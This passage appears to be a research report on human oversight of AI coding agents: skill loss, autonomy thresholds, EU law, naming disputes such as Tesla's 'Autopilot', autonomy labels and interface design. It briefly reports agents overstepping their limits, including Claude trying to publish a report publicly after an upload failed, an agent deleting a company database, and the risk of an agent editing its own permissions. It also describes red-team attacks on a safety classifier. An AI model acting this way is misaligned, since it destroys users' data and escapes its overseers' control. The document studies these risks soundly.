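Developers may not need to keep every skill. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports that programmers read less documentation when they use AI, and suggests that they are getting better at designing software and directing agents instead. Forgetting the exact syntax of a command probably does little harm when an agent can supply it. But developers need to debug and read code to check what the agent has done, and Shen and Tamkin found that AI use impaired the learning of both skills.

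AI reviewers might take over that checking too. Anthropic's classifier already catches many more dangerous commands than its testers did. Users would then mainly have to say what they want, which they don't forget how to do by coding less. But they would still need to recognise when an action conflicts with what they want, and that can take technical knowledge if the tool doesn't explain the consequences. Mitchell and colleagues argue that making human oversight unnecessary would take advances that nobody has yet demonstrated.

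Another reply is that the effect depends on how people use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the 12 people who relied on the assistant to write or debug their code averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another 12, who asked conceptual questions or requested explanations, averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that people who put more independent effort into logic puzzles improved more, while how often they asked the AI for help made no clear difference.

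This is encouraging, but the participants chose their own approach, and those more eager to learn may have asked better questions. Asking for explanations didn't obviously help in Balepur and colleagues' experiment. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, while the 25 who copied the task instructions into their prompts averaged 65% (some students did both). Those 25 were nearly the whole agent group, which suggests that most people will choose the approach that takes the least effort if the tool allows it.

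A more optimistic reply is that supervision is a skill, and people will get better at it. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) cites evidence that experienced Claude users are substantially more successful than newcomers. They also interrupt Claude Code more often, though both patterns may partly reflect who keeps using the tools. Someone can also become very good at getting useful work from an agent without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

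### What would settle it?

A useful experiment would follow professional developers for a year. Half, chosen at random, would give agents as much work as they liked, and the other half would work without AI two days a week. The researchers would test everyone at the start, after six months and after a year on debugging unfamiliar code without AI, finding planted errors in an agent's changes with their usual tools, and explaining code from their own project. Everyone would then work without agents for a month and retake the tests. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also proposes a protocol for testing people after AI assistance ends.

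| Result for the group that delegates freely, compared with the other group | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Worse at debugging alone and at finding planted errors | Mitchell and colleagues' position |
| Worse at debugging alone, but equally good at finding planted errors | Supervision doesn't need the lost skill |
| Better at finding planted errors | Supervision is a skill that grows with use |
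| Worse only at explaining their own project's code | Unfamiliarity, with skills intact |
| Worse at first, but recovers during the month without agents | A temporary habit of relying on AI |

To test whether the way people use AI matters, the researchers would also have to assign ways of using it at random, for instance by having some developers write their own diagnosis before seeing the agent's.

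The planted errors matter most for deciding whether a person is still in charge. A developer who debugs more slowly alone but catches every serious mistake is still a good supervisor. The researchers would need to plant errors like those current agents make, and update them during the year as the agents changed. Beginners would need a separate, longer study because they have no earlier skill to compare with.

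## At what point should a system count as autonomous?

A planted-error experiment would show how well developers supervise their agents, but someone writing a contract, a safety rule or a product description often needs to decide whether a system counts as autonomous. Autonomy comes in degrees, so any cutoff is partly a choice, like a speed limit, though some cutoffs are better than others.

Here are five candidates. A system counts as autonomous if:

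1. *Outside change:* it changes anything outside the conversation.
2. *Irreversible step:* it does something irreversible, or something outside the environment assigned to it.
3. *Settled decision:* its recommendation in practice settles the decision.
4. *Long run:* it takes more than a set number of steps or minutes between one human judgement and the next.
5. *Missed errors:* its human reviewers fail to catch a set share of planted errors.

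The last two need numbers. Suppose the limit for a long run is 50 steps or 30 minutes, and reviewers have to catch at least half of the planted errors. The same five hard cases can then test every threshold:

- **Completion:** a developer presses Tab to accept three suggested lines in auth.ts.
- **Self-merging pull request:** an agent proposes a change, the tests pass, and automatic rules merge it and put it on the live website.
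- **Long plan:** a developer reads and approves a plan, and the agent takes 200 steps inside the project folder, which has a saved earlier version.
- **Half-second approval:** an agent asks to run `git reset --hard`, which will discard two hours of uncommitted work, and the developer presses Enter half a second later.
- **Cleared command:** a classifier lets the agent rename some project files without asking anyone.

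| Case | Outside change | Irreversible step | Settled decision | Long run | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | No | No | Depends on the developer | No | Depends on the developer |
| Self-merging pull request | Yes | Yes, if the live site is out of bounds | Yes | Yes, if nobody looks for 30 minutes | Yes, as nobody reviews it |
| Long plan | Yes | No | Yes, for whatever the plan left open | Yes | Depends on the final review |
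| Half-second approval | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is a habit | Not by itself | Almost certainly |
| Cleared command | Yes | No | Yes | Not by itself | Yes, as nobody reviews it |

### Changes and irreversible changes

The outside-change test is the easiest to apply, because a tool's list of abilities is nearly enough to decide the result. The test narrowly separates the completion from the other four cases. Pressing Tab to accept a completion and pressing Enter to run a command both cause software to change something, but the developer can see the whole effect of Tab on the screen beforehand, while a command may do more than its text suggests.

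The test's main problem is that it covers too much. Nearly every current coding agent counts as autonomous under it, even one running in Manual mode while a developer studies every edit.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets an even lower bar. It covers only systems with some autonomy. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a program has enough if it generates an output that nobody controlled manually or specified exactly. That output can be a recommendation, so the completion tool qualifies. The guidelines aren't binding, and this threshold only helps determine which systems the Act covers, not whether anybody is supervising them.

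The irreversible-step test resembles the one Anthropic uses for auto mode, whose classifier targets actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked it. Only the destination made the second attempt dangerous, which is why the classifier now checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted location.

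This test depends on the services around an agent as well as the agent itself. When Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions through its API, a request like the one that destroyed PocketOS's database became reversible, though the agent had not changed. People can also reverse only the changes they know about. Anyone could have corrected Lovable's backwards login check in minutes, yet more than 170 apps went live with it. The long plan gets a "no" on this test even if nobody reads what the 200 steps did. The test is therefore a good way to decide when to stop an agent, but it is poor at showing who is in charge.

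### When a recommendation settles the decision

Unlike those two tests, the settled-decision test can apply to a chat assistant that has no tools but whose advice people follow obediently. It has a precedent in European data protection law.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the case, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but cited trade secrecy and wouldn't say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that it only supplied information to its business partners, who made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked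 the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) how to interpret the law.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

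In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, C-634/21), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the applicant's score was insufficient. The judges also wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, wouldn't have to explain it, and the bank generally wouldn't be able to.

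Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result rested on a factual finding about how banks use the score. The judges didn't say what percentage of refusals would be enough, and they left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring. The European Commission later proposed changing Article 22. But a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi.

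Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions about people, so lack of review alone doesn't make an agent's edit to auth.ts an automated decision under it. The reasoning is still useful for software because it focuses on how much a recommendation determines the result, rather than who formally decides. In the self-merging pull request, the agent only makes a proposal, but no person's opinion can affect what happens next.

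This reasoning is harder to apply when a person does answer. An approval rate of 97%, like that of Claude Code's users, isn't enough to show who is deciding. A better test, which requires planting errors, is to change the recommendation and keep everything else the same. If developers approve bad commands about as readily as good ones, the agent's proposal determines the outcome.

A threshold that covers advice is useful even for tools that can't act, because experiments on automation failures suggest that people may become less able to take over once a machine helps choose the action.

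### Counting steps and planting errors

The long-run test comes closest to measuring actual autonomy. With a limit of 50 steps, the long plan would need a check after steps 50, 100 and 150. But no sensible limit would have flagged the PocketOS deletion, which took a single request.

If the half-second approval restarts the count, a developer who presses Enter every few minutes without reading can keep an agent under the limit all day. Otherwise, somebody has to work out which approvals were real judgements. Timing can rule some out. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 seconds to judge a request with only a short description, so half a second is almost certainly too little. But a slow approval doesn't show that the developer read the request, because they may have been away from the keyboard.

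Planted errors measure this more directly. The testers who refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands would fail even if the pass mark were one in five. The command the classifier cleared also counts as autonomous under this test, because no human reviewer is there to catch anything. That is correct as a description of who is in charge, but it does not mean the command is more dangerous, since the classifier did much better than the testers.

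A small test can easily give the wrong result. Suppose a company plants ten errors and reviewers must catch at least eight to pass. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run will fail about one time in three, and one who catches only 60% will pass about one time in six. Where the errors are also matters. A developer might catch every mistake in a plan and still miss most of those in the 200 steps that follow.

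### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires effective human oversight of some systems but doesn't set a pass mark. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the rule, oversight has to match a system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. More autonomy therefore calls for more suitable oversight, with no single point at which a system becomes autonomous. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

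- understand what it can and can't do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

Summer Yue had nothing like that last ability when she ran to her computer to stop OpenClaw. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some policing, migration, border and asylum cases.

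*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective. A planted-error test could help, because a reviewer who misses nearly every error isn't in a position to override the system.

Article 14 applies only to *high-risk* systems. These are certain AI systems in products such as medical devices and machinery, and systems for listed purposes in eight sensitive areas. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes biometrics and critical infrastructure among these areas, and employment and credit assessment are also covered. An ordinary coding agent usually won't be high-risk. The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* count an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not one that manages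 trouble tickets or optimises a network. An agent that took a car rental company's bookings offline probably wouldn't be high-risk either, but one intended for screening job applicants could be.

These rules don't apply yet. The original date for the eight areas was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

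### Where developers would draw the line

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. The team analysed written answers from 448 people, covering 1,535 tasks. Three language models sorted each answer by the most autonomy the developer would accept. Two researchers recoded a sample, and their results closely matched the models'.

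The scale had five levels: no AI, suggestions only, AI work that takes effect after the developer signs off, AI decisions that the developer may veto, and full automation. The median was AI work with a sign-off, and 74% of answers accepted that much autonomy or less. Another 10% accepted an optional veto, and 16% accepted full automation. (These are shares of answers, not of people. Where an answer fell between two levels, the researchers counted it at the lower one, so the 74% may be slightly high.)

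The amount of autonomy developers accepted depended heavily on the kind of work. For design and planning, and for work such as mentoring and communication, the median answer was that AI should only make suggestions. Developers accepted more autonomy in testing, code review and security than in writing code, perhaps because checking is already part of that work.

Choudhuri and colleagues also found that developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI move from suggesting to producing the work. One said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". Different factors predicted whether developers would move from a required sign-off to an optional veto. They were less willing to do so for tasks they identified with and more willing for demanding ones. Their willingness on demanding tasks is a little worrying, since mistakes in those tasks may also be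 hard to spot.

The survey covers a single company that encourages AI use, and only 1,193 of the 8,000 developers invited responded. The researchers had to drop 412 of those responses because the written answers contained too little information. The remaining answers are probably out of date. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), which appears to use the same survey, dates it to July 2025, before many developers had used agents.

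The Microsoft survey also measures how much autonomy developers would accept, rather than how much they give their agents. Wu and colleagues asked about the autonomy developers do give, and found that it varied much more between developers than between activities. Developers also differed widely in the Microsoft survey. Kind of work, feelings about the task, experience and attitudes explained about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy, and adding each developer's general tendency to the statistical model raised this to 49%. Many developers will therefore find any given threshold too strict or too loose.

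If most developers want to sign off on AI work before it takes effect, the outside-change test is stricter than their standard, because it counts an agent as autonomous even when its work waits for approval. But the survey doesn't measure how carefully developers would insist on reviewing the work, and a half-second approval also counts as a sign-off. Choudhuri and colleagues warn of a "hollow orchestrator", someone who keeps the job title but can no longer understand what they approve.

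### Who could game each test?

Once a threshold has consequences, somebody will have a reason to stay just below it.

| Test | Who could game it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Outside change | A vendor | Sell an agent that only proposes changes, and a separate product that carries them out |
| Irreversible step | The company using the agent | Assign it the whole cloud account, so that almost nothing is out of bounds |
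| Settled decision | The company using the agent | Have reviewers reject one proposal in ten, whatever its quality |
| Long run | A vendor | Pack 200 operations into four scripts and count four steps, or ask trivial questions to restart the count |
| Missed errors | Whoever runs the test | Plant obvious errors, or warn reviewers on the day |

The missed-errors test also has to count how many good proposals people refuse, or reviewers who reject everything will score well. Some vendors would also like reviewers to fail, because a company that sells automated review benefits from planted errors that are hard for people to catch but easy for its own classifier.

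An independent tester with a secret set of errors would help with both kinds of bias. Anthropic has accepted a similar arrangement for its classifier with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo attacked the classifier, shared some of its successful attacks so that Anthropic could improve it, and then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Over both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. A tester could do the same for human reviewers, but would need new errors each time because people remember the old ones.

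### Different lines for different purposes

Suppose the developer's half-second approval destroys a colleague's work and the two of them want to know who should pay. The settled-decision test prevents a company from avoiding responsibility by pointing to a person who had no real influence, as SCHUFA pointed to the banks. But this developer had a chance to read the prompt. Who should fairly be liable depends on what the prompt displayed and whether the developer could have understood it. The average reviewer's catch rate can't settle that, and calling the agent autonomous shouldn't automatically excuse the developer.

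For safety, the test has to work before harm occurs. The irreversible-step test suits this best because a program can apply it to one command at a time. The program would stop the `git reset` but let the agent rename its files. Planted errors can then show whether stopping to ask a person helps or the command needs a stronger barrier.

Someone choosing a product needs to know whether it is autonomous before using it, so the test can't depend on how attentive that person will turn out to be. The outside-change test meets this requirement. So does a long-run test under the product's default settings, provided the step count restarts only at approvals the product waits for. Before installing either one, a buyer could then tell a completion tool from an agent that runs for 200 steps.

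## What would an honest label say?

People see a product's name before its settings, so the name works as a label even if the vendor chose it as advertising. The usual names for AI products come from human jobs and aviation, and all of them are vague. An *assistant* sounds like someone who waits for instructions. A *copilot* helps the captain but can also fly the plane alone. An *agent* acts on someone else's behalf, so the name at least suggests action. An *autopilot* holds a plane on course while the crew supervises it, but people unfamiliar with flying may think it needs no supervision.

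### Tesla's "Autopilot"

The best-known dispute over such a name is about cars. From May 2021, Tesla advertised driver-assistance features on its website as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system that could make whole trips without any action by the person in the driver's seat. In November 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, filed accusations against Tesla because the cars could not drive themselves.

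An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025, found the names misleading, and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a milder penalty. The DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin.

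Tesla stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had also ended Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada in January 2026. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) notes that this steered owners towards the company's other system, now called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which costs $99 a month. The DMV accepted that name, although "Supervised" contradicts "Full Self-Driving".

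Tesla has sued to overturn the ruling. According to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), the company argues that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing clear, repeated statements that it doesn't make the car autonomous. Tesla also objects that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor.

### What names do to drivers

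In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, commissioned a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers about the names of five driving systems then on the market. The driver has to supervise all five systems throughout. Each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). The drivers weren't told the brands or what the systems did.

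IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of people asked about the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for names such as "Super Cruise" and "Traffic Jam Assist". Six percent thought it would be fine to nap, compared with 3% for the other names.

Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey didn't represent its owners or people with experience of Autopilot. That is a fair objection, but owners get things wrong too. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan vehicles with partial automation. Most owners of every brand thought the car kept helping to centre itself in the lane while they steered, but in the Tesla and General Motors vehicles, steering switched that help off.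 Many owners of systems that require hands on the wheel also thought they could drive hands-free for extended periods. This survey shows that owning a car and regularly using its automation don't prevent such mistakes, though it doesn't show that names caused them.

An experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, comes closer to testing Tesla's argument about disclaimers. Ninety drivers learned about the same system in the same model of Cadillac, with the branding covered up. Half read or heard about "AutonoDrive", in materials that emphasised what the system could do. The other half learned about "DriveAssist", in materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Neither version contained anything false or left out important safety information. Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a highway.

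*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020) found that nearly everyone in both groups understood that they had to keep paying attention. But the AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe that the system could avoid vehicles at its sides, even though all the materials said it couldn't. These drivers also spent 30% more time with their hands off the wheel (Fortune, 2020) and were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control.

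The experiment changed the name and the emphasis together, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the name alone. Advertisers usually change both too. The result suggests that a correct disclaimer doesn't cancel out an enthusiastic description, which weakens Tesla's defence.

A modest name can also mislead. *What's in a Name* (2017) reports a survey in which names containing "Assist" left people unsure whether the system was assisting the driver or the other way around. The same confusion could easily arise with a coding "assistant" that writes the code while a developer approves its commands.

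### Labels that reassure

Labels on coding tools often make the tool sound less independent than it is, which helps to reassure people who might object to it. GitHub Copilot kept its name when it gained an agent mode, and Codex's "Ask for approval" setting lets the agent edit project files without asking. "Autopilot" had the opposite effect, making the car sound more independent than it was, which helps to sell cars.

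The "Needs approval" setting in Anthropic's Claude chatbot is a clearer case of a label that didn't match what the software did. When Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without asking, the technical record in their browser showed the request marked "approvalRequired: false".

Overstating a tool's autonomy causes different mistakes from understating it. Drivers who believe that a car can manage alone may stop watching the road. A manager who believes that an agent asks before every change may run it on a machine with access to live data, without a sandbox or a separate backup. Users probably complain less about understatement until something goes wrong, because the tool seems to do more than the vendor promised.

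### Certificates from an outside body

Vendors can gain from both kinds of mistake, so Feng and colleagues propose that somebody else issue the label. Their *autonomy certificate* is a digital document that gives the highest level, on their five-role scale, at which an agent may operate. It covers one combination of model, prompts and tools in one environment. A developer would get one as follows:

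1. The developer gives the outside body a working agent to test, together with an *autonomy case*, which is an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher.
2. The body runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent passes, the body issues the certificate. If it fails, the developer revises the agent or the case and tries again.
4. The certificate stays with the agent's other technical details, where developers and other agents can read it.

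The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a company, or a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's specifications or environment changed. Feng and colleagues give the examples of a new tool that can alter a database, and a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. Small changes could go through a faster review.

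A maximum is hard to prove by testing because it is a claim about every run. Suppose an agent skips a required approval in one task out of 100. If the body tests the agent on 50 tasks, there is about a 61% chance (0.99<sup>50</sup>) that no approval is skipped. The maximum is much easier to verify when the program around the model enforces the approval, since a tester can then inspect the program's rules instead of sampling the model's behaviour.

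Users' settings are a bigger problem. The renewal rules deal with changes to the agent, but a developer using Claude Code can change how much it does alone by pressing Shift+Tab or saving an allow-rule. There are at least three ways to handle this, and each has a cost:

- **Certify the most autonomous setting.** The certificate stays true whatever the user does. But nearly every coding agent would then get a high level, including those that people run with a prompt for each edit.
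- **Lock the settings.** The certificate applies only where an administrator prevents changes. This could suit a bank, but many individual developers would refuse it.
- **Certify each configuration separately.** This is the most informative option, but saved rules create far too many combinations for anyone to test them all.

The most workable option seems to be testing a few common configurations and having the certificate lapse when a user switches to any other. Even then, two companies with the same certificate could supervise their agents very differently. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a level 4 agent is about as risky as a level 5 agent if a single approval is the only safeguard against a risky result.

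People also have to understand the level on the certificate. Wu and colleagues originally planned to ask developers about autonomy using the same five roles, from operator to observer. Pilot participants found the options hard and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a five-point scale from close human supervision to independent agent work. The pilot consisted of think-aloud sessions with only three people, and classifying one's own agent is harder than reading a label somebody else has filled in. Still, these were the kind of people who would use the label, and they struggled with its main terms.

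### Labels on finished code

Software projects already label AI's involvement in code, most often with a line in a *commit*, a saved set of changes to a project. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes agents that list themselves as co-author, appear as the main author, or add a line such as "Generated by: Claude". The same line can appear on a commit that the agent made alone and on one that a developer corrected first.

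Developers can also switch these lines off or delete them. *Agent or Human?* (2026) cites a dataset in which 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human work contained explicit signs of an agent. That figure excludes any agent that left no trace. In *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025), a study of 14,300 commits, most developers acknowledged AI tools in some way, but very few credited them with writing code. Some may fear their colleagues' reaction, though commits with explicit credit received only slightly more scrutiny.

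The Linux kernel uses an "Assisted-by" line that names the AI tool and the model. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires a human to review all AI-generated code, sign off on it and take full responsibility. The label is the same whether the AI fixed a comma or wrote everything. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed dropping the model's name, which he considered free advertising with little useful information. At least one maintainer was already removing the entire line.

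Other projects ask contributors how much of the work AI did. One of them, picoclaw, has three categories, quoted in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026). "Fully AI-generated" means that AI wrote the code and the contributor "reviewed and validated it", so a contributor who submits AI code without checking it has no truthful category to choose.

VisiData, an open-source data tool, has a more detailed scale. Pwanson, in *Using AI to Contribute to Open Source*, lists eleven levels, from 0 (no AI) to 10 ("Rogue bots, zero human attention"). Any contribution that involves Claude Code or a similar tool is at least level 4, and contributors have to name the model at level 4 and above. The upper levels depend mainly on how much the human understood and checked, which is unusual and useful. Pwanson wants to know whether a contribution took hours or ten minutes, because that affects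 how much effort he should spend on it.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has adapted this idea in its ACORN project. ORNL's *Autonomy* describes six levels, from "Manual" to "Machine only", based partly on the SAE levels for cars. Wohlgemuth, who wrote the code that converts VisiData's levels into ACORN's, had to merge some of them:

| ACORN level | VisiData levels | Difference lost |
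|---|---|---|
| Machine as primary | 5 and 6 | Whether the person understood every line or only most of the code |
| Human supervisor | 7 and 8 | Whether the person spent significant time testing or a few minutes looking |
| Machine only | 9 and 10 | Whether anybody had asked for the work |

Someone who pays attention for a few minutes can therefore count as a "human supervisor". The shorter scale is easier to use, but it loses some of the information a reader would need to judge whether anyone was in charge.

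All these labels describe the code but not what the agent did while writing it. If an agent deletes a test database and then produces a tidy, well-reviewed fix, the commit gets the same label as any other. The label also comes after the work, too late to help someone decide whether to let the agent run.

### A sample label

A label for the agent itself could show what the agent does without asking, who or what checks its actions first, which actions no one can undo, what happens when something fails, and who can change these settings. This fits Salerno and colleagues' finding that users want to know whether an action matches what they asked for, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

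Suppose the developer repairing auth.ts has some uncommitted edits, a saved allow-rule for `python *`, and access to a test database that has no backup. The label for Claude Code might look like this:

| | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Does without asking | Reads project files; runs any Python program | Reads and edits most project files; runs commands that the classifier allows |
| Checked first by | The developer, for most edits and other commands; nobody, for Python | A classifier, for Python and most other commands; nobody, for most project edits |
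| Nobody can undo | Loss of the uncommitted edits; deletions from the test database; anything sent to outsiders | The same |
| On failure | After a refusal, the agent may try another way; the developer has to notice and repair any damage | After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent asks the developer, who still has to notice and repair any damage |
| Who can change this | The developer, with a key press or a saved rule; Anthropic, by changing the default for anyone who hasn't saved one | The same |

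This product needs two labels, and neither describes an agent that is more cautious than the other in every respect. If the developer deleted the `python *` rule, Manual mode would need a third label.

A label printed on a website therefore can't stay accurate for long. The program could fill in most of the rows because it has access to the current mode and rules. It can't check whether the company backs up its test database, so a person has to complete the third row. The settings also don't show whether the developer reads the prompts, but a company that plants errors to test its reviewers could add the share they catch.

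*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a platform for scientific computing, shows why the last row matters. Its coding agents can edit the user's workflow and data folders freely, but they always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder. Otherwise, an agent could edit its own configuration and give itself more permissions. A complete answer to "who can change this?" should therefore include whether the agent can.

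### Would anyone read it?

Many users wouldn't see a detailed label. In October 2026 a US appeals court ruled that Tesla buyers couldn't sue as a group over a statement on the company's website about its cars' hardware. There was no proof that all of them had seen it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. A coding agent's label could easily end up on a similar page.

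A label can be useful even if few people read it. The person who approves software for a company may read it on behalf of 500 developers. A label also gives outsiders a specific claim to check, as Michael and Roesner did with "Needs approval", whereas a vague name like "assistant" is much harder to prove wrong.

If vendors chose the wording of the label, they could leave out whatever was inconvenient. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) audited privacy controls in 30 AI products and found that only 40% of the settings and actions had a documented default state. A label with fixed questions would make such gaps visible as empty rows.

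Punishing vendors for misleading names afterwards is too slow to be enough. Tesla's disputed marketing began in May 2021, and the company dropped "Autopilot" in California almost five years later. Anthropic announced a change to Claude Code's default mode and made it a week later. Requiring vendors to update the label before such a change takes effect would suit software better than suing them afterwards.

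The hardest objection to answer is that people remember one word and forget a table. *PegasusAI Studio* uses both a table and a one-word name for each of its three levels. In "assist", the agent only answers and proposes, and in "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The names are easy to remember, but the default level, "approve", lets the agent edit project files without approval, so someone who knew only the name would get this wrong.

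Vendors could keep the short word, base it on what the agent does under its default settings, and link it to the table. "Asks first" would be accurate only if the agent asks before every change. For Claude Code in auto mode, "acts without asking" would be closer to the truth than "assistant", though nervous managers would probably buy fewer subscriptions.

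## Which interface designs show how far an agent is acting alone?

A label describes an agent before anyone uses it, but once the work starts, the developer depends on the interface to see how much the agent is doing alone and possibly to stop it.

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. One asked for "making autonomy bounded, observable and reversible", and the researchers used those words to name three kinds of answer:

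- **Bounded:** the agent works within limits, such as permissions and approval checkpoints.
- **Observable:** the agent shows what it is doing and why.
- **Reversible:** people can undo its mistakes, or at least contain the damage.

Of the 175 answers, 59% asked for at least one of these. Observability came up in 35% and reversibility in 19%. The most common request, in 66%, was simply for agents that do the work reliably. Wanting a feature doesn't prove that it helps, but the three words are a convenient way to compare designs:

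| Design | Observable | Bounded | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent mode display | Shows what the agent may do without asking | No | No |
| Checkpoints during a task | Show the work so far | The agent waits for an answer | No |
| Prompts that state consequences | Show what one action would do | Only if the person refuses | Show whether undo exists, but don't provide it |
| Dashboard | Shows what several agents are doing | No | No |
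| Activity log | Shows what the agent has done | No | Helps people find what to undo |
| Undo | No | No | Yes, for the actions it covers |
| Autonomy that adapts to the developer | Only if it shows what it has learned | Can tighten or loosen | No |

Designs that only inform a person depend on that person noticing a problem and acting in time, whereas a firm limit works even when nobody is watching.

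### A mode display that stays visible

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) proposes fourteen guidelines for designing automation that people work with. One is that a display should always show the current mode, what the system does and aims for in that mode, and what would make it switch. The system should also clearly notify people of every change.

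Claude Code's status bar names the mode but leaves most of the rest to the documentation. A fuller display might read:

> Auto mode has been on since 10:42 because it is the default. Most project edits run without review. A classifier checks most commands. Your rule for `python *` is off. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, prompts will return.

Even this would help only someone who looked at it, and pilots often miss mode changes shown on their displays. Interrupting people at every change would be harder to miss but would soon become tiresome, and Jalaeian and colleagues also warn against needless interruptions. A reasonable compromise would be to ask for confirmation when a change gives the agent more freedom, and otherwise just update the display. Switching from plan mode to auto mode would then take an extra key press, but switching back would not.

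The evidence for the guideline is indirect. Eight practitioners used an early version of the guidelines to assess five designs, and thirteen others used a revised version to assess two technologies each. Their comments improved the wording, but nobody measured whether displays that follow the guideline reduced mode errors. Jalaeian and colleagues say the guidelines still need testing in practice.

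A mode display shows what the agent is allowed to do, but not how much it has done since someone last checked. A counter, such as "41 actions since your last review", could show this, but it would mislead if it reset every time someone approved a prompt without reading it.

### Plans and checkpoints

After a person approves an agent's plan, a checkpoint partway through the work shows them what the agent has actually done rather than what it intended to do. The rest of the work has to wait until they answer.

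In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. When something went wrong, the participants usually checked the result, searched the agent's history for the mistake, corrected it, and had the agent redo the work from there. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

The researchers built a mathematical model that places checkpoints to minimize the expected total time. To see the trade-off, suppose the login update takes 20 one-minute actions and each check takes two minutes. In one version nothing goes wrong, and in the other the agent makes a mistake in action 4 that spoils everything after it, and the next check finds the mistake.

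| When the developer checks | No mistake | Mistake in action 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 22 minutes | 41 minutes |
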